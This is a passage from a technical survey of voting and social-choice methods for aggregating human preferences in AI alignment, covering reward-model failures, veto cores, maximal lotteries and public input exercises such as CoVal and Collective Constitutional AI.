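All hundred people prefer C to B, but the learned scores put B above C. The best-fitting weights are 0.62 for warmth and only 0.06 for detail, although everyone wants more detail.

This happens because the votes split 70 to 30 on every pair except B and C, however far apart the replies are. The best fit to these votes spaces A, B and D about evenly. Warmth alone produces that spacing, so detail gets almost no weight. The unanimous votes on B and C have little influence because those two replies have nearly the same features.

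Ge and colleagues prove that when scores are weighted sums, any rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can also go against a unanimous preference. They propose a rule, Leximax Copeland, that fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the reply with the most head-to-head wins among those that a weighted sum can still put there without reversing a unanimous preference. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy later found the same failure in more flexible reward models.

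Few developers will meet this exact case, because real labellers rarely agree perfectly. But the same problem can also arise without perfect agreement. If two features usually appear together in the training replies, the reward model may credit one of them with the effect of both, and a setting that everyone agrees on can end up wrong.

### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons show which reply people prefer but not how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much welfare this can cost. Everyone's true scores lie between 0 and 1, and the chance that a person picks A over B is

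1 / (1 + e^(β × (score of B − score of A)))

The number β measures how reliably people pick the reply they prefer. When β is large, they nearly always pick it, even if they prefer it only slightly.

Suppose β is 10, and 81 people score reply A at 0 and reply B at 0.05. The other 19 score A at 1 and B at 0. The 81 pick B 62 per cent of the time and the 19 almost always pick A, so B wins 50.4 per cent of all comparisons. Reward training therefore favours B, even though B's total score is about 4 and A's is 19. More data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the comparisons would look the same if all hundred people liked B very slightly better than A.

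Distortion is the best possible average score divided by the average score that a method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. In the example it is 4.7. One of the methods that Gölz and colleagues study is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win comparisons instead of maximising a score. For large β, they prove these limits:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
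|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | at most about β/2 |
| RLHF, with no limit on how far the model moves | at least about β, at most a multiple of β² |

So no method can guarantee much more than Nash learning does. RLHF does worse, and the gap becomes exponential when developers limit how far the model may move from its starting point, as they usually do. If they don't draw the compared pairs independently at random, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

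More consistent labellers make these limits worse, because inconsistency is the only sign in comparison data that a preference is weak. The limits describe worst cases and are a poor guide to a typical population. They matter most where a minority cares much more than the majority, as patients with a rare disease might about refusals of medical questions.

Collecting slightly more information from each person can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The time people take to choose may also show how much they care.

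### Lotteries over replies

A single set of scores puts the replies in one order, even when majority preferences form a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model should instead choose its replies by a maximal lottery. A lottery gives each reply a probability, and it is maximal if a reply drawn from it gets, on average, at least as many votes as a reply drawn from any other lottery.

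A maximal lottery gives all the probability to a majority-preferred reply if there is one, so in the caution example it always picks level 5. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three of five people rank blue first. A Borda count elects red by 7 points to 6, while the maximal lottery always picks blue.

Probabilities are useful when there is a cycle. In the 23-voter example by Conitzer and colleagues, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A therefore gets 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11, so C, the Borda winner, is the least likely choice.

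Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning leads to such a lottery. Developers first fit a model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. They then train the language model against versions of itself, rewarding it when its reply wins. Training aims for an equilibrium, where no other way of answering would beat the model's more than half the time. Developers again add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so the result only approximates the lottery.

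Adding exact duplicates of a reply to a maximal lottery does not change the probabilities of the other replies. The duplicates and the original share the probability that the original would have had alone. Near-duplicates can change the other replies' probabilities, however similar they are to the original. Suppose 50.1 per cent of people prefer reply X to reply Y, so X gets all the probability. A reworded version of X is then added, which 50.1 per cent prefer to X but only 49.9 per cent prefer to Y. The three replies now form a cycle with equal margins, and Y's probability jumps from zero to a third. Such jumps require a near-tie, so they are less likely when majorities are clear.

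If people's preferences over a single caution scale are single-peaked, no cycles arise and the lottery picks the median person's favourite level. If a cycle does arise, the system's caution would vary at random from one reply to the next.

### Loss functions for other voting rules

Nash learning does without a reward model. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the reward model and change only the loss. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair in the wrong order costs more the further apart its scores are. Their Soft Kemeny loss levels off instead:

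1 / (1 + e^((score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply) / τ))

This is close to 0 when the scores agree with the labeller and close to 1 when they don't, and it switches between the two more sharply as τ gets smaller. Its sum over all comparisons therefore roughly counts how often the scores disagree with people's choices. The Kemeny rule selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements, and that ranking always puts a majority-preferred option first.

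Their other loss, Soft Copeland, also levels off for large gaps and has an extra term that keeps the scores finite. An and colleagues prove that it puts any single pair in the order the majority prefers, but it isn't clear that it implements the Copeland rule for a whole set of replies. When the loss levels off completely, its sum over all pairs also counts disagreements, which should lead to Kemeny's ranking. The Copeland and Kemeny rules can differ only when majorities form a cycle or tie.

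In simulations with five to nine options, the Bradley–Terry loss often failed to rank the majority-preferred option first when people had different preferences. Soft Kemeny always ranked it first, and Soft Copeland did when the majorities were stable. Bradley–Terry training also failed to find the Copeland winner when there were cycles or near-ties, and its rankings stayed further from Kemeny's throughout.

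These simulations gave every option its own free score and didn't involve a language model. Real training may be harder, because a loss that levels off does little to correct a pair that is badly out of order. The Bradley–Terry loss corrects such pairs most strongly. For a single caution scale, larger panels and majority labels are probably an easier way to get the level that most people prefer.

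## Approving a range of behaviour instead of one setting

A group doesn't always have to agree on a single setting. A provider could let each business that uses its model choose any caution level within a permitted range, much as a speed limit lets drivers choose any speed below it. The group then only has to decide which levels to permit.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) call this problem collective consent. Each person scores every option and accepts those that reach a cut-off they set. A rule combines people's responses into a permitted set, which can contain all, some or none of the options. Someone else may later choose any option in the set, so Dong and colleagues require each one to be defensible on its own.

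Suppose everyone in the caution example accepts any level within 4 of their ideal point. As before, level 5 would win an approval vote, with all 100 approvals against 65 each for levels 3 and 4 and 58 for level 9. To approve a range, the organisers also have to decide whether anyone may choose 3, 4 or 9.

### Reasons for blocking an option

Dong and colleagues give three reasons for blocking an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately harms a cohesive minority, or a clearly better option is available. They propose a separate rule for each.

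The approval threshold deals with low support. It permits an option if

people who accept it ≥ α × all people

The right α depends on the decision, since some decisions might need 90 per cent support and others only 40 per cent. With α at one half, the threshold permits all four caution levels. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only rules that assess each option independently of the others, treat people alike, treat equally good options alike and never count extra acceptance against an option.

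A threshold depends on how many people object, not on who they are. The 35 people who oppose level 3 all belong to one group, and level 3 is the worst option for all of them. The count would be the same if they had nothing else in common.

The disapproval veto core protects groups like this. A group S blocks an option c if nobody in S accepts c and

share of options that everyone in S prefers to c > 1 − (people in S / all people)

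This is Moulin's proportional veto core with the added condition that people can't help block an option they accept. Alamdari and colleagues applied Moulin's version to whole policies. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) lists earlier uses of it, including choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

Under the formula, each of the hundred people holds 1 per cent of the veto power, and excluding one of the four levels takes 25 per cent. To block a level, a group needs enough veto power to exclude that level and every other level that some member likes no better. Group D has 35 per cent, so it can block level 3. To block level 4 it would need 50 per cent, because it likes level 3 less and would have to exclude both. Groups A and B reject level 9 and have 42 per cent between them, so they can block it together, though neither could alone. The disapproval veto core therefore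 permits levels 4 and 5.

The members of a blocking group must all prefer the same options to the one they block. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, show that without this requirement every option can be blocked. If one person ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, each of them can block their own last choice. Together they can also block b, because the first person prefers a to it and the second prefers c.

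Dong and colleagues also prove that a rule must block at least everything the disapproval veto core blocks if it meets these conditions:

- If a group rejects every option and everyone else ranks the options in the opposite order, a group with a share p of the people can block its worst share p of the options.
- Whether a group can block an option depends only on its own members' answers.
- A group keeps its veto over an option when a member comes to prefer more of the other options to it, or to accept more of them.

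The disapproval Smith set handles clearly better options. It compares options in pairs, and in each pair

votes for c over d = people who accept c but not d + people who accept neither and prefer c

The set contains every option that can reach all the others through a chain of wins or ties. Level 5 beats levels 3 and 4 by 35 votes to 0 and level 9 by 42 to 0, so only level 5 is in the set. If one or more options are acceptable to everyone, the set consists of exactly those options.

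People who accept both options in a pair have no vote on it. If the organisers add level 6, which all hundred people also accept, the disapproval Smith set permits both 5 and 6, although 65 people prefer 5. That makes sense if the aim is only to decide what to permit.

### Majority support and minority protection together

The disapproval veto core can permit an option that most people reject, as long as its opponents don't agree on enough better ones. Doubling everyone's veto budget would prevent this, because any majority could then exclude the whole list. But it would also double the power of small groups, so that ten people in a hundred could block a fifth of the options.

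Dong and colleagues' approval-weighted veto core instead measures a group against the number of people who accept the option. A group S blocks c if nobody in S accepts c and

people in S / people who accept c > 1 − share of options that everyone in S prefers to c

It also blocks any option that nobody accepts. If more than half of the people reject c, they outnumber those who accept it, so the left side is greater than 1 and they can always block it. A small group that objects to an otherwise popular option has only slightly more power than under the disapproval veto core.

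The next table shows the share of options that a group drawn from a hundred people can block, no matter how the others answer.

| People in the group | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 35 | 35% | 54% | 70% |
| 49 | 49% | 96% | 98% |

In the caution example, group D has 35 people against the 65 who accept level 4, which gives the group a budget of 54 per cent. That budget covers both level 3 and level 4, so only level 5 remains.

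| Level | People who accept it | Majority threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65 | Permits | D blocks | D blocks |
| 4 | 65 | Permits | Permits | D blocks |
| 5 | 100 | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| 9 | 58 | Permits | A and B block together | A or B can block alone |

The approval-weighted version also avoids an odd effect. Suppose seventy more people join who accept only level 5 and rank the levels 5, 9, 4, 3. Now 112 of the 170 people reject level 9, yet the disapproval veto core starts to permit it. Groups A and B make up only 24.7 per cent of the larger population, just short of the 25 per cent they need to block level 9, and the newcomers can't help much because they like levels 3 and 4 less than 9. Under the approval-weighted veto core, adding people who reject a blocked option can never cause it to be permitted, because they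 don't add to the number of people who accept it.

### Permitted ranges on a continuous scale

On a continuous scale, the price of excluding a range of levels is its share of the scale's length. If the organisers allow any value from 0 to 10 and everyone still accepts levels within 4 of their ideal point, the rules give these ranges:

| Rule | Permitted caution levels |
|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 1 to 9 |
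| Disapproval veto core | 3.5 to 7.8 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 5 to about 7.2 |
| Disapproval Smith set | 5 to 7 |

Under the disapproval veto core, group D blocks the lowest 35 per cent of the scale and group A blocks the highest 22 per cent. The median, 5, is in every range, and every other permitted level is a minority winner. These rules therefore still allow minority winners and only limit which ones somebody may choose later.

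The ranges depend on which options the organisers list. Suppose someone adds levels 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6 to the original list of four. The disapproval veto core then permits 5 and 9 instead of 4 and 5. To block level 9, groups A and B must now also block the three additions, which they like even less, and that takes 57 per cent. Group D now needs only 29 per cent to block both 3 and 4. The three additions change the result even though the rule permits none of them. The approval-weighted veto core still permits only level 5, but seven such additions would make it permit level 9 too.

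Extending the scale has a similar effect. If it runs to 20, the disapproval veto core permits levels from 2.5 to 9 instead of 3.5 to 7.8, because people use much of their veto budgets on high levels that nobody wants.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) defines the veto core for any probability distribution over the options. The standard version weights every option equally. Organisers could instead give near-duplicates less weight, as Procaccia and colleagues do in reward training, but they would still have to choose the distribution, which determines how much each veto is worth.

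A computer can quickly find the permitted set under all of these rules when the list of options is finite. On a single continuous caution scale, people can work it out by hand, but Dong and colleagues don't know how to compute the whole set when options vary continuously in several ways at once. The disapproval veto core can permit two packages of settings while blocking a package halfway between them, so organisers couldn't always describe the result as a range for each setting.

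Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully and leave strategic answers to later work. On the caution scale, if everyone in group D pretends to reject all levels below 6, the approval-weighted range starts at about 5.4 instead of 5. If the provider then picks the permitted level closest to the median, group D gets a more cautious system. One member lying alone would not change the result, and the same lie by the whole group has no effect under the disapproval veto core, where group D's budget runs out at 3.5.

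### When nothing passes

The permitted set also depends on how much people are willing to accept. With the original four levels, the rules give:

| Tolerance | Majority threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Disapproval Smith set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4, 5 | None | 5 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5, 9 | 4, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5, 9 | 4, 5, 9 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |

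At tolerance 1, only level 4 has majority support, and group D blocks it under the approval-weighted veto core, so no level has majority support without being blocked. Moulin showed that any rule that guarantees groups more than a proportional veto must sometimes leave no option in this way.

The disapproval veto core always permits something, which can be worse than permitting nothing. Suppose three people choose among four options. Each person ranks a different one of the first three options last, and rejects both that option and the fourth. Each can block their own last choice, so only the fourth option is left, which nobody accepts. Dong and colleagues use a similar example against Moulin's original rule, but the disapproval veto core gives the same result unless people get more than the standard budget. The approval-weighted veto core permits none of the four options.

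Finding that no option passes can be useful. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) consider the strictest case, in which everybody must accept the result. They argue that if no option passes, developers should add safeguards or design new options instead of continuing to search the same list. That works before a release, but a system already in use has to run at some level while people look for a better one.

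### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues compared the rules on five collections of elections:

- In CoVal, people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable.
- The simulated elections had 50 voters and five options each.
- The political data came from surveys in which people gave both approvals and scores or rankings.
- The kidney elections applied 301 people's weights to 100 randomly generated patients.
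- The Moral Machine elections again treated each country as one voter, this time on 100 random policies for self-driving cars.

The next table counts the elections in which the majority threshold permitted at least one option that a minority could block under the disapproval veto core. It also counts the elections in which the disapproval veto core permitted at least one option that fewer than half of the people accept.

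| Data | Elections | Majority threshold leaves a minority unprotected | Disapproval veto core permits an option with under half support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Simulated | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In a typical kidney election, only 8 per cent of people accepted the least popular option that the disapproval veto core permitted, and in a typical political election only 4 per cent did. The political figure probably exaggerates the problem, because many voters ranked only their favourites and Dong and colleagues treated the remaining candidates as tied. These ties make it harder for a group to show that it prefers other candidates to the one it wants to block.

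The results most relevant to graded settings come from 100 simulated elections in which people and options lay at random points on a line. The majority threshold left a minority unprotected in 68 of them, compared with 2 of 100 when the options varied in two dimensions. The disapproval veto core permitted an option with under half support in 23 of the elections on a line and 90 of those in two dimensions. A likely reason is that people at one end of a line all dislike the options at the other end, so they easily form a group that agrees on what to block. A plain majority threshold therefore seems a poor choice for a caution scale, though these elections had only five options each.

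The approval-weighted veto core made neither mistake in any election, as the proofs guarantee. But in simulations with 5 to 50 options, it permitted a little under 30 per cent of them, about half as many as the disapproval veto core.

None of these rules reliably removes options when a clearly better one exists. In 175 of the CoVal elections, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone. The majority threshold and both veto cores each also permitted some other answer in at least 132 of these. Dong and colleagues prevent this by applying the disapproval Smith set to the options that the approval-weighted veto core permits, which keeps the guarantees of both. In the kidney elections, this combination usually left about one option out of 100. It is probably too strict for a provider that wants to give its customers a choice, because one person's objection excludes an option whenever everyone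 accepts another.

### The ARIA project on safety preferences

Dong and colleagues' work belongs to a project called Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, funds the project as part of a wider programme described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has £59 million to develop safety standards for advanced AI, including ways to write formal specifications and check proofs that a system meets them. The value of such a proof depends on the specification, and people disagree about how much risk the specification should allow. The project is one of six that ARIA funds to connect the technical work with society. *Three Postdoc Positions in Computational Social Choice and AI Safety* (Brill, 2025) advertised research jobs on the project starting in October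 2025.

A University of Warwick job advert says the project models people's preferences as sets of acceptable probability distributions. A safety team, for example, might accept any system that gives harmful replies to at most 0.5 per cent of risky prompts. Developers can adjust such rates by randomly sending each conversation to one of several versions of a model. The share of conversations sent to each version is a graded setting.

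Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, give an example with two versions of a chatbot.

| Version | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1% | 15% |
| Permissive | 0.9% | 3% |

A safety team wants at most 0.5 per cent harmful replies, and a customer wants at most 10 per cent refusals. Neither version alone meets both limits, but any mixture that sends 50 to 58 per cent of conversations to the cautious version does.

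People may be unable or unwilling to state their limits, but they can usually say whether a particular mixture is acceptable. Choo and colleagues therefore use only yes-or-no answers. With two versions, they can find each person's limit by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Their method finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that there is none, often without learning everyone's limits.

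Suppose a regulator allows only 0.3 per cent harmful replies. At least 75 per cent of conversations must then go to the cautious version, but the customer allows at most 58 per cent, so no mixture satisfies both. The obvious fallback, choosing the mixture that the fewest people reject, is hard to compute even when all the limits are known, and it ignores how far a mixture misses someone's limit. For example, only the customer rejects a mixture with 75 per cent cautious conversations, and the same is true at 100 per cent, but refusals exceed the customer's limit by two percentage points in the first mixture and five in the second.

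Teh and Goldberg instead measure, for each person, how far the mixture is from one that person would accept, and combine these distances into a single number to minimise. If that number is the average, every mixture from 58 to 75 per cent cautious does equally well. If larger distances count more than proportionally, the best mixture is halfway between the two limits, at 67 per cent. Harmful replies are then at 0.37 per cent and refusals at 11 per cent, so neither the regulator's limit nor the customer's is met. The method treats the safety limit and the convenience limit as equally important unless the organisers give people different weights.

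Asking a random sample of people is enough to get close to the best mixture, and the number of questions needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the population. But the answers don't always show how large a violation is. With three or more versions, someone might accept only one and be exactly at their limit there. Their answers then show which mixtures they accept, but not how quickly the others get worse for them.

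The method assumes consistent answers, which suits automated tests better than human reviewers. It also assumes that people care only about average rates. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) notes that this generally fails for people who also care how much results vary. Averages can be misleading for refusals, because someone who gets a refusal from the cautious version can start a new conversation and may reach the permissive one.

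## How public exercises have combined people's answers

OpenAI, Anthropic and several university groups have asked members of the public how AI systems should behave. Their best-known exercises collected rankings of sample replies, ratings of criteria or votes on statements, rather than values on a scale such as a caution level. The organisers still had to combine conflicting answers into one policy or score.

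### OpenAI's 2025 survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

Participants, who didn't read the Spec, each saw 5 to 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by how well they followed the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

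The 80 per cent figure depends on how the reasoning model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI focused on preferences that many participants shared and turned them into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to participants' rankings. The automated method works much like majority rule, because a change that improves the match with 60 people and worsens it by the same amount with 40 raises average agreement, however strongly the 40 object.

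OpenAI's staff decided on the proposals without a vote by anyone outside the company. They adopted some for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. The reviewers considered risks that people can't judge from single replies, such as whether a more permissive rule would help someone manipulate the public on a large scale. They were also less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy.

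### CoVal: rating criteria from −10 to 10

The same participants also rated criteria for a good reply, such as "give a factual reply only". Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these ratings in *CoVal*, which covers 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. For each prompt, a participant rated six criteria on a scale from −10 to 10. A positive number meant the reply should meet the criterion, a negative number meant it should not, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

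A criterion that a reply meets contributes

mean rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

The reply's score is the sum of these contributions, divided by the highest sum any reply could reach. The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria with more ratings, so a criterion needs sixteen times as many raters to count twice as much.

Suppose sixteen people rate three criteria for a reply to a medical question, and one of them adds a fourth.

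| Criterion | Ratings | Mean | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite a source | 12 people give 6, four give 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Use bullet points | All 16 give 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Open with a strong warning | Eight give 9, eight give −8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mention a helpline | One person gives 10 | 10 | 10 |

All sixteen people feel strongly about the warning, but it counts for half as much as bullet points, which hardly anyone cares about. A reply without the warning still scores 21 out of 22. If one of the warning's eight supporters had skipped the prompt, the mean would have fallen slightly below zero, and the formula would have counted the warning against a reply. Publishing the share of people on each side alongside the mean would reveal such a split.

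The helpline contributes the most, although only one person rated it. This can happen in CoVal because participants didn't see the criteria that others had written. If the formula added ratings instead, the citation would contribute 72 points and the helpline 10.

Many of the criteria conflict, so Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version called CoVal-core. A language model rewrote negative criteria as positive ones, merged those with the same meaning, and selected up to four with the highest average ratings that were compatible with each other. People reviewed the model's work. The full list for a question about polygyny in rural Senegal includes one criterion that the response should give relevant Islamic context and another that it should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, but the short list contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core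 often reflects the dominant views among participants.

They tested both versions with 982 people, who ranked three replies to each of up to 20 prompts. One was the reply that participants in the original study had ranked highest, and the other two were rewrites of it. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, with the full version putting 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the group and the short version 76 per cent. The two versions agreed with each other on about 90 per cent of pairs, so the pruning made little difference to how these replies were ordered.

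The researchers ranked the replies for the group by averaging the positions people gave each one. This is a Borda count, so the test measures how well CoVal predicts a Borda ranking, not whether it finds the reply that a majority prefers to every other.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that other prompts, participants or ways of combining the ratings would produce different criteria and scores. They suggest reporting results for subgroups or under several weightings when people are split, instead of one definitive ranking. They used the scores to compare five of OpenAI's models, not to train one. Because the individual rankings are public, other researchers can apply different rules to them, as Dong and colleagues did with their consent rules.

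### Agreement votes on statements

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let the public write the rules for a language model in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own replies. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements proposing principles and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people can agree with, disagree with or pass on each other's statements.

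Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, and it found two such groups. The organisers selected statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction for statements that have few votes. Suppose one group has 80 people and the other has 20:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
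|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Second | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

The first statement ranks higher on a simple count of agreement, but the second ranks higher on group-aware consensus, which gives each group the same influence whatever its size. Stray's equal-approval standard for neutral answers also does this.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own constitution. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test of social stereotypes, and the two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

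Near-duplicate statements don't split the vote on Polis, since people can agree with all of them. But they can distort training, because it uses principles drawn at random from the constitution, and an idea that appears five times has five times the influence. The organisers merged similar statements before training.

Agreement votes are less useful for matters of degree. Someone who wants caution level 3 and someone who wants level 9 can both agree that an AI system should avoid causing harm. The statement passes easily, but the developer still has to choose the level.

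### Quadratic voting and unequal voting power

In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues varied the voting rule. Their 183 participants were people with visual impairments and people from the Global South. The participants discussed how an image generator should handle prompts such as "A nurse is helping a CEO", where it has to choose the gender and appearance of both people. They then voted by dividing tokens among four options.

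Under one rule, each token counted as one vote. The researchers call this ranked voting, although people divided tokens instead of ranking the options. Under quadratic voting, each person's votes for an option equalled the square root of the tokens they gave it, so four tokens counted as two votes and nine as three. In some groups, everyone had the same number of tokens, while in others a fifth of the people held 80 per cent of them.

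Quadratic voting reduces the power of people with many tokens. In the unequal groups, each large holder had sixteen times as many tokens as each of the other members. If each person puts all their tokens on one option, the large holders have 80 per cent of the votes under the ordinary rule but 50 per cent under quadratic voting.

Quadratic voting also makes vote splitting less damaging. Suppose each of the hundred people in the caution example has 100 tokens. The 65 people in groups A, B and C divide theirs equally among levels 3, 4 and 5, and group D gives all its tokens to level 9. Under the ordinary rule, level 9 wins with 3,500 votes, against about 2,170 for each of the others. Under quadratic voting, levels 3, 4 and 5 get about 375 votes each, and level 9 gets only 350. But if the list had a fourth similar level and the 65 people divided their tokens equally among all four, each of those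 levels would get 325 votes and level 9 would win. Level 9 also wins on the original list if everyone gives all their tokens to their favourite.

The next table shows the average share of tokens that participants gave each option in the first round of the experiment, which had 102 people.

| Rule and tokens | Keep the current model | Use more information about the user | Track the user's preferences | Let users add tags |
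|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Quadratic, unequal | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Ordinary, equal | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Ordinary, unequal | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |

Sharma and colleagues report that different rules produced different winners. In these averages, however, tracking the user's preferences came first under every rule, and only the runner-up changed. The averages count everyone equally, so large holders in the unequal groups could still have changed the official result.

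Participants gave the second option about 11 percentage points less under quadratic voting. The overall difference between the rules was statistically significant, but not when the analysis allowed the rule's effect to depend on how the tokens were distributed. Each group had only 24 to 27 people, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect.

In a second study, reported in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues asked 114 Americans how a model should describe a clip from the 2020 presidential debate. The option of giving more specific facts had the highest average share under all four arrangements. It led by 10 to 17 percentage points in three of them, but by only 2 points in the one that combined quadratic voting with unequal tokens.

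Participants in the first study rated quadratic voting fairer, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. However, quadratic voting works best when people can save tokens for issues they care about more. Each of these experiments held only one vote, so unused tokens had no value, and people with mild preferences had as much reason to spend all their tokens as people with strong ones.

### Simulated juries

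Researchers can compare more rules by fitting a model to each person's past answers and using the models' predictions as votes. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, did this with data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), in which 1,500 people rated replies from different language models. As *PRISM-X* (2026) explains, the participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing the underlying score from 1 to 100.

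Freedman fitted a separate reward model to each of 1,029 participants and drew a jury of ten from them. She also simulated jurors from the sixteenth and twentieth centuries by asking language models trained on historical texts to answer as invented people. The juries ranked ten replies to the question of whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. The table shows which reply won.

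| Jury | Jurors | IRV | Copeland | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteenth century | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Twentieth century | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| PRISM | 10 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| All three together | 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The choice of rule changed the substance of the PRISM jury's answer. Reply 2 says that men and women have distinct natural roles, while reply 9 asks whether the law should distinguish between men and women at all. If reply 9 beat every other reply head to head, then replies 2 and 5 won even though a majority preferred reply 9 to each of them. The results don't show whether it did, because Copeland also selects a winner when majorities form a cycle.

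The ten PRISM jurors disagreed almost as much as ten people can. The average correlation between their rankings was −0.091, and the lowest possible for ten rankings is about −0.11. The replies' Borda totals must therefore have been nearly equal, so one juror with different views could easily have changed the winner. The four rules agreed when the jurors' rankings were more alike, and when the historical jurors made up two thirds of the combined jury. The rules also agreed when the only replies were "Yes" and "No", because with two options all four follow the majority.

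However, the short version casts doubt on the simulated jurors. The PRISM jury chose "Yes", but IRV and Borda selected a reply from the longer list that opposes equal treatment. The twentieth-century jury chose "No", but every rule selected a reply from the longer list that begins with "Yes". The reward models may have been responding to the style of the replies as well as the position they took. Freedman presents the test as an illustration and draws no general conclusions about how often the choice of rule matters.

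*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) also used PRISM, training versions of a small Llama model on feedback from differently composed groups of participants. It then ranked four of these versions and the original model using the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules, which all gave the same order.

### Combining ratings before training

The experiments with juries and tokens changed the winner of a vote but didn't train a model on the result. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues combined one set of ratings in five ways and trained models on each version. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. About three people on average rated each of the 1,761 replies for toxicity and other qualities, and they disagreed about roughly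 85 per cent of them.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

These results are averages over seven models, and a language model scored the toxicity of their replies. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than taking the majority's rating. Requiring unanimity did worst, probably in part because it left only about 260 replies to learn from. Averaging and majority voting both give one rating per reply, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap between them. A more likely reason is that an average preserves part of a minority's judgment. If two people rate a reply's toxicity at 2 and a third rates it at 5, the majority rating is 2, but the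 average is 3.

Reducing the five-point rating scale to toxic or not toxic, and dropping neutral ratings, lowered the effect from 0.242 to 0.198.

Ali and colleagues treat a larger reduction in toxicity as better alignment. That is a reasonable measure of safety, but it doesn't show which method represents the participants best. If most of them were content with blunter replies, the method that reduced toxicity most could have moved the model further from what they wanted.

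### A separate vote for each stage of development

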